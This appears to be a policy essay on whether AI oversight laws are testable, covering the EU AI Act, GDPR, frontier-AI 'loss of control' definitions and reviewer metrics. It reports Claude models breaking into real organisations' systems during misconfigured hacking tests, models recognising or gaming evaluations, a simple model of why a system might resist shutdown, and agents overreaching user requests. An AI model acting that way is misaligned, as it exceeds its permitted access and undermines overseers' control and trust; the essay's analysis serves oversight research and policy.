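The clause on automation bias requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to defer to a machine, but not that they resist it. An overseer who can define automation bias may still approve every recommendation the system makes.

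The rule on two persons looks closest to an engineer's test. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An inspector could look for two confirmations in the log, with times and names. How much protection they give depends on the word "separately". If each reviewer wrongly confirms a false match with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both get it wrong with probability

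q² + ρq(1 − q)

Suppose q is 10%. If the reviewers' errors are independent, both reviewers confirm 1% of false matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both confirm 5.5%. If the second reviewer copies the first, both confirm 10%, the same as with one reviewer. The log would look the same in all three cases.

The rule also has a large exception for police, migration, border control and asylum uses, where EU or national law can lift the two-reviewer requirement as disproportionate.

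### How a standard is meant to supply the test

The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that in European product law, legislators usually specify the safety outcomes, and technical standards describe how to reach them. In principle, then, the vagueness of Article 14 is deliberate and temporary.

The Commission asks Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The system undergoes a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. For most uses in Annex III, providers do this assessment themselves.

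Human oversight already lacks testable detail in the request for standards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods of assessing compliance, "where applicable". For accuracy, it adds that providers must choose, declare and reliably measure their metrics. For human oversight, it contains only two sentences, which call for specifications covering everything in Article 14, the text the standards were supposed to make testable. The general part of the request refers readers to these two sentences for special requirements on particular kinds of system, but they contain none.

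*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), accepts that no standard can prescribe oversight measures for every system. It still expects "verifiable outcomes" and criteria for testing whether oversight reduces risk, using human participants where necessary. A standard written that way would restore most of what the statute leaves out, but the brief doesn't bind the people writing the standards.

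### Where the oversight standard stands

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards supporting the EU AI Act, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The August date was never realistic, because the Commission signed the new request only ten weeks before that deadline. According to CEN-CENELEC, the first standard came out in July 2026 and covers providers' quality management. The others were still in development in October.

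Human oversight has moved between documents. An early draft combined it with logging and transparency, and comments on that draft closed in November 2024, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. In March 2026 the institute registered a separate part on transparency and human oversight. By August, human oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October.

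Judging by its table of contents, the German standards body DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is encouraging. It has a clause on "reaction timeframe", which the statute lacks, and clauses on both awareness of automation bias and testing for it. The draft distinguishes continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review afterwards. It also covers the independence of reviewers for biometric systems, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which is the problem Singapore raised about air defence. The value of these clauses depends largely on whether they set limits or let providers choose and document their own. For example, "The provider shall determine a suitable reaction time" would be a poor substitute for a number or a method of calculating one.

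CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards. If the public enquiry goes well, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. If they do this for human oversight, even a well-founded objection that a clause is untestable might not change the first edition.

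Outsiders have trouble following how these decisions are made. One complaint to the European Ombudsman asked for the experts' affiliations and the committees' working documents to be made public, according to the Ombudsman's account of the case. In November 2026, the Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness matters more here than for most product standards because a committee that decides how long an overseer may take to react, or how many errors they may miss, is deciding how much protection a job applicant or borrower gets.

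### What the new timetable changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay is meant to ensure that standards and support measures are ready.

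The Commission had proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than those same two dates. Legislators dropped the link to the standards and kept the dates, so, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, the duties will apply whether or not the standards exist. Companies can now plan around fixed dates, but the duties can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early. Under either version, companies could face duties with no test for compliance if the standards are late.

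The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 14. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the reform as a whole is more cosmetic than real and mainly gives the EU more time. That seems right about oversight, although an unfinished standard does need more time.

The amended Act makes a related rule, on "AI literacy", less testable. Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy, but the amendment adds that they need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. Article 26 still requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but a regulator who wants to set a minimum score on a competence test now has less support in the text.

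### If the duty comes before the standard

If the oversight standard isn't ready by December 2027, a company that sells recruitment software will assess its own product against the text of Article 14 alone. If it concludes that people can oversee the product effectively, it can put it on sale without an outside body's agreement. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". After an incident, the company could defend whatever oversight arrangement it had as the best one possible.

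The same uncertainty can hurt cautious companies. A large provider can pay lawyers to defend its interpretation, but a small one may delay a useful product because it cannot tell whether its own is good enough. Langer and colleagues expect small businesses to suffer most.

Providers of biometric systems, by contrast, may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a government. Some product makers face a similar condition. The notified body would have no agreed test either. Two notified bodies could examine the same face-recognition system and reach different verdicts, and a provider can choose which one to approach.

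National regulators can fill some of the gap. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guideline on Article 14. Such guidance helps companies prepare, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity, and guidelines from the 27 member states could differ.

### If the standard requires only paperwork

A finished standard could also be reliable without being valid. Langer and colleagues describe a checklist that an auditor might use to confirm that the overseer has been told about over-trusting AI and adequately trained, and that there is a stop button.

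Two auditors applying such a list would seldom disagree, except over the word "adequate". A bank would pass with a loan officer who attended the course, signed the form and approved all 10,000 of the software's recommendations in a year. It would pass even if 300 of those recommendations were plainly wrong, because no item on the list concerns wrong recommendations.

The alternative is to test the oversight itself. Researchers would plant known errors in the system's outputs and count how many the overseers catch. This is much more valid but takes a lot of work. If overseers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to five points either way takes about 320 planted errors. If one case in twenty contains an error, overseers must review 6,400 cases, which takes more than 200 hours at two minutes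 each. Someone may then have to repeat the test after a software update or for a different bank.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using the tests where a checklist gives unclear results. But a bad checklist can give clear results, and then no test would follow. It might be better to test when the stakes of the decision are high, or when the log contains no overrides. A log without overrides doesn't prove that oversight has failed, since the system may be accurate, but it is easy to find and is a good reason to look further.

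### South Korea's duty

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so its oversight duty applies nearly two years before the EU's. The duty covers "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan screening. Article 34 requires businesses that provide such AI to manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, protect users, keep documents and arrange for human management and supervision.

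The Act contains nothing on supervision beyond that phrase. It has no equivalent of the European list of abilities, so its wording does not require an overseer to be able to understand, override or stop the system. The Act leaves the details to a presidential decree, which deals mainly with disclosure and records. Businesses must publish the main points of their measures on their websites, along with the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI, and keep the supporting documents for five years.

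An inspector could check this in ten minutes by looking at the website and calling the number. But the check establishes only that a supervisor exists, and Nigeria's delegate in Geneva had warned about this kind of nominal involvement. Publishing a supervisor's name is still useful because an injured person or a journalist then knows whom to ask. Article 14 does not require companies to publish a name.

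Enforcement is mild. The science ministry can order a business to correct a breach of the oversight duty, and the business faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars) only if it ignores the order. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The ministry may publish more detailed measures and recommend that businesses follow them. This guidance could eventually serve the same purpose as a European standard, but following it would not give a business a legal presumption of conformity.

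### "Meaningful" involvement under data protection law

European law has an older oversight problem that regulators and courts have had years to work on. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

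The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add a person to the process, because they can then argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. On a literal reading, one employee who clicks "confirm" would be enough, and the article sets no minimum for what that employee must do.

Europe's data protection authorities set a minimum standard for human involvement in their GDPR guidelines, revised in February 2018. The involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

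An investigator can test some of this by checking whether the reviewer had permission to change the outcome, whether the relevant file was open on the screen, and for how long. The reviewer's actual influence is harder to establish, but it at least concerns what happens to decisions. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning for the AI Act can take cues from the GDPR.

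Courts then applied the idea to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. In 2021 an Amsterdam district court accepted that Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved in the decisions. In April 2023 the court of appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown the human role to be much more than symbolic. The two courts' disagreement over the same dismissals suggests that the test is not very reliable. But the appeal ruling also made the test more useful by requiring the company to prove that its reviewers mattered. Companies that expect to have to prove this have a reason to keep records of what their reviewers do.

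The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court therefore looked at how closely the outcomes followed the score, even though a separate company made the final decision.

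### How much of a test the courts restored

Regulators and judges gave "solely" a meaning that the legislature had not written down. They identified properties to look for (authority, competence, access to the data, influence on the result) and accepted the pattern of past decisions as evidence. They did not set a threshold, so although relying on a score in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, nobody knows whether relying on it in 80% of cases would be.

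Britain kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 put the standard of "meaningful human involvement" into statute. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no such involvement. The Act still doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count.

The GDPR test also differs from Article 14 in that it establishes whether a person had a real part in a decision, while Article 14 is about whether oversight reduces risk. A loan officer who overrules good recommendations out of prejudice has a real part in the decisions but makes the outcomes worse. A low override rate is weak evidence either way. An officer who changes 2 decisions in 1,000 may have caught the only two errors, or may have caught two of 50 and missed the rest. Distinguishing these possibilities requires cases where the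 right answer is known, which courts rarely have but a standard could require.

Judges could eventually clarify "effectively overseen", as they did "solely", but they can rule only on disputes that reach them, after the harm has occurred. The GDPR had applied for five and a half years before the SCHUFA ruling. At the same pace, a comparable ruling on Article 14 would come in mid-2033.

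## "Loss of control" in laws on frontier AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns people who supervise a particular product, such as recruitment software. Laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) also address the larger worry that people might become unable to direct or stop a model. Lawmakers and AI alignment researchers both call this "loss of control".

### Alignment and control

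A system is aligned to the extent that it pursues the aims its developers meant to give it, and under control to the extent that people can correct or stop it, whatever its aims. A badly misaligned model is still under control if it runs on one computer that anyone can unplug, while a model that manages a power grid exactly as intended might be out of control if nobody could switch it off.

Some researchers expect the two problems to arrive together. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that AI far more capable than people would very likely pursue the wrong goals, with lethal results. Control might fail too, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off. Suppose a system values finishing its task at V, expects a shutdown command with probability p, and could resist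 the command at a cost of c. It gets (1 − p)V on average if it complies and V − c if it resists, so resisting is better whenever

pV > c

Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction even when its goal gives it a reason to resist. It is unclear how well the simple model of AI as a goal maximiser describes current systems, which don't obviously maximise anything. But the model shows why developers can't assume that a system with a harmless task will let people stop it.

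Control is easier to test than alignment. A developer can order a shutdown and time it, or have one team direct a model to cause harm while another tries to prevent it, and count how often the second team fails. For alignment, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra sees no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

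### What the legal wordings turn on

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state law specifically about frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and their developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

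| Text | Wording | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Harm that followed |
| SB 53, deception | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | An act of the model |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" | An act of the model |
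| EU Code of Practice | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | An ability people have lost |

California uses "loss of control" more broadly when explaining the law than when imposing the duty. The legislative findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), list loss of control as a catastrophic risk alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. A press release from the bill's author, on the California State Senate website, lists "loss of model control" as something companies must report and doesn't mention injury. The injury condition is in the definition itself, as a committee of the California State Assembly set it out.

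Requiring a death or injury makes the definition more reliable, because officials will seldom disagree about whether someone was hurt. It also excludes the events most useful as warnings. If a model copied itself to a rented server and ran there for a month, the developer would not have to report a loss of control unless someone died or was injured. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn enough from. "Loss of control" also remains undefined, so even after an injury the developer could argue that it never lost control.

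The deception clause fills part of this gap because it doesn't require an injury. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. An assessor would also have to distinguish deception from a mistake. Members of the public can report incidents as well, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), but they will rarely have seen the logs.

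New York's 2025 wording did not require an injury either. It covered autonomous behaviour and the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". Either counted only if there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The earlier wording is still a useful contrast, because under it the state would have learned of a dangerous act before anyone was hurt.

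The European wording is the closest to what researchers mean by control. It describes a risk that companies must assess before anything has gone wrong. But it doesn't specify a failure rate for "reliably". A developer could run enough shutdown drills to support a stated failure rate, but that rate applies outside the drills only if the model behaves the same way there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

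Three US proposals from late 2026 would let the government act earlier. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The decision to block a model would rest on a forecast of what it might do, so the government could act before anyone had lost an ability or suffered harm. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would depend on an act by the model, and presumably also on harm, since a court needs a loss to compensate.

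### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill built by the same external partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

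Anthropic found the incidents only by looking back through its records. It found the first three in a review of 141,006 test runs and disclosed them on 30 July. That review missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. One eventually concluded that it was on the real internet and stopped, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the test from earlier points. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third, Claude Mythos 5, kept going despite considerable evidence that it was affecting real systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no goals beyond the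 assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

In July, Anthropic had instead considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's account that the company also told Congress the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that claim. A law that depended on what the model believed might therefore have led to different verdicts in July and September, although the models' actions were the same.

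### Did people lose control?

The New York wording is an earlier version and the EU Code describes a risk rather than an event, so applying them to these incidents is partly a thought experiment. Still, the answers differ quite a lot depending on which text is applied.

| Definition | Do the incidents fit it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, loss of control | No | No reported death or injury |
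| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Probably | Whether the events showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | Whether people can direct a model when they don't know what it is doing |

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone was physically hurt, so these incidents were not reportable losses of control under California's law, even though one model took user data from a real organisation and deleted records. The deception clause probably doesn't apply either, because Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to subvert the company's controls, though it did find weak evidence that what the model said about its situation sometimes differed from its internal state.

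New York's clause on failed controls fits this incident well, because the barrier between the test and the internet was a technical control that failed. The clause on autonomous behaviour is harder to apply. The testers had asked the models to break into a target, but the prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope, and one model attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. A prosecutor would argue that nobody had requested an attack on that company, while a defence lawyer would argue that the model was told to attack a company with that name and did so.

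It is also debatable whether the incidents showed an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known alignment failures can be, which is a reason to think they did. But it also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack.

The European wording covers several abilities, and people seem to have kept some and lost others. Staff could presumably have shut the models down during any of the runs, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. But staff were plainly not directing the models reliably, since the models went somewhere staff believed they could not go. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't, which is almost the opposite of resisting shutdown. It may be fairest to say that people could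 have stopped the models but didn't know they needed to. The Code's wording doesn't settle whether that counts as loss of control.

The New York text would apply differently to a separate incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. No barrier to the internet had failed, because the testers hadn't set one up. The clause on failed controls might therefore not cover this incident, in which case the state would have to rely on the clause about autonomous behaviour.

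Testers can turn definitions based on acts into a rate, which is a clear advantage. Anthropic ran several models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. A regulator could complete the test by setting a maximum rate. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is rightly cautious about whether the 30% figure would hold in the real world.

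### What METR could confirm

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating rests on eight claims. An outsider can partly test whether safeguards would limit the harm, by staging harmful acts and counting how many the safeguards stop. It is much harder to test the claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the company's threat modelling is "sufficient".

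METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

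The reason matters because it has an expiry date. As a rough illustration, let m be the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, c the chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and f the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is then

m × c × f

With invented values of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.5, the risk is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If a later model's greater capability raises c from 0.01 to 0.5 and nothing else improves, the risk becomes 0.05, or 1 in 20. Someone who accepted the lower risk because c was small would have no grounds for accepting the higher one.

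METR's reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report also led them to think its monitoring was somewhat weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

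METR got much more access for a later project on a different risk, AI that speeds up AI research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers move faster, which is legitimate if one worries about the pace of AI, but the redactions leave outside readers unable to repeat the assessment.

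Even with good access, METR didn't fully agree with Anthropic. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreement is to be expected if, as Cotra argues, companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly verify or falsify. Auditors can't do much about that by themselves, because someone has to settle what a claim means before the audit starts.

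### "Where appropriate" in the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. The governments included France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the "absolute necessity of implementing rigorous evaluation standards". The developers' own commitment in the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is softer. They agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

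These qualifiers leave open who decides when an evaluation is appropriate. If the developer decides, it can decline an evaluation by judging the risk to be low, even though the evaluation was supposed to measure that risk. The reference to existing practices also makes a breach hard to show, since a company that continues as before can say it has complied. METR's light review in October and its high-access assessment in November would both satisfy the wording. The signatories could have named the kinds of model that always need outside testing and still left some flexibility for other cases, such as a small update to a weak model, which hardly needs weeks of testing.

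A stronger sentence in the declaration commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". It doesn't include the qualifier "where appropriate". How much this commitment adds depends on the standards, which many countries don't have yet.

The commitment on shutdown is more concrete. Developers promise a dependable way to halt any model operations "within their control", even while a model is in training or used only inside the company. An inspector could ask for a demonstration and time it, though the declaration sets no time limit. The phrase "within their control" probably excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded, which is reasonable because the developer can't switch those off. It also seems to exclude a model that has escaped from the developer's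 computers, which is when people would most want a shutdown to work.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The declaration lists "loss of control" as a risk but does not define it. It also does not define "AI control incidents", though the signatories see value in sharing information about them and agreeing on how to classify them. Anthropic's four incidents would be a good place to start, because the company has signed the declaration and already published a detailed account of them.

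## Measuring whether a human reviewer changes outcomes

In everyday use, most oversight rules rely on a person to review an AI system's recommendations and approve or override them. These rules are meant to ensure human control, but an organisation can usually comply by showing that a reviewer was present, which is poor evidence that the reviewer would have stopped a bad recommendation.

One reason is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A reviewer may act on bad advice, or may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is better than their own judgement. When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified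 a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### Scoring a reviewer

A useful score has to separate how well reviewers recognise errors from how readily they override. Signal detection theory does this with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people who check AI-assisted work:

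d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides, and F is the share of right outputs the reviewer overrides. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is about −0.84 and z(2%) is about −2.05. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling them apart.

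In an invented example, two reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Total overrides | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10 of 50 (20%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 29 | about 1.2 |
| Reviewer B | 1 of 50 (2%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 20 | 0 |

Both reviewers satisfy a rule that a human must approve each output. Reviewer B did no better than someone overriding 20 cases at random, but an inspector who counted overrides would see 29 and 20 and probably think the two were doing much the same job.

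Reviewer A can tell wrong from right to some extent, but may still make things worse. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and overriding a right output produces a wrong decision, the share of wrong decisions after review is

e(1 − H) + (1 − e)F

Reviewer A's rate of wrong decisions is 0.04 + 0.019, or 59 in 1,000. Reviewer B's is 68 in 1,000, and with no reviewer it would be 50. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so needlessly overriding just 2% of them adds 19 errors, while Reviewer A corrects only 10. Reviewer A is worth having only if a missed error does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a needless override. That is easy to believe when the error is a strike on a civilian, but less so when it is a mistake with a job advert.

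Reviewer A could also catch more errors by overriding more readily, without getting better at recognising them. With the same d′, Reviewer A would then catch about 32 of the 50 errors but also override 190 correct outputs. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of needless overrides.

When a reviewer catches none of the errors, or all of them, z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of outputs, so 0 of 50 becomes 0.5 of 51, or about 1%.

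### What the experiments found

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers for discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and the researchers paid them according to how a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided alone. A second group had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

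The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. They tended to favour women when deciding without AI, but tended to disfavour them when using the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

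Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants ignored so much advice that they earned no more with AI than without it. Participants overrode nearly half the recommendations, but the AI's bias still affected the outcomes, so a high override rate doesn't prove human control.

In the experiment, it is also harder to say which outputs are wrong. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one (91.7% against 84.5% in the banking version), so a tester who cared about repayment would mark different recommendations as errors than one who cared about fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which an employer's software selects three of ten women and four of ten men. A common numerical rule would flag that as unfair, but it is unclear whether the overseer has to accept the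 software provider's definition of fairness. Someone has to decide which outputs count as wrong before anyone can calculate d′.

Human review fails in a more familiar way when AI agents carry out tasks rather than recommend decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action themselves, some left the review to a model, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money or deleting files.

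The 35 people with standing rules faced 245 overreaching actions between them, and 148 went ahead. A person had approved 133 of those 148, so an audit that looked only for human approval would have passed nine in ten of them. People who approved each action separately blocked about 20 percentage points more but still let through roughly 40%.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from three features whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier tasks, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 university-educated young people from nine countries. The cadets failed to follow correct advice about as often as the young people did (44.4% for the cadets and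 45.1% for the young people).

Those percentages include every trial analysed, whether the advice was right or wrong. An oversight test is better served by measuring how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. The researchers estimate this at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but people who can't do a task unaided are still poorly placed to check a machine that does it.

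Experience also protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

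There is also decent evidence that reviewers do not always show automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, whereas five of the nine used crowd workers, who had little reason to read the advice carefully. Three studies did find bias in experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence for it was much weaker. The radiologists don't fit this pattern, so expertise probably reduces automation bias by an amount that varies from job to job.

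Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) argued that such policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the aircraft experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it, while more knowledge corrects this. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, as happened with Reviewer A.

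### Review times in military targeting

Nobody outside the armed forces can calculate d′ for the people who approve air strikes. Public debate has been about how long those people take to decide.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli officers had approved strikes on people in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as suspected militants. One source said that staff normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male (excerpt in Longreads, 2024). An officer told the Guardian, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" (quoted in UPI, 2024). The sources were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

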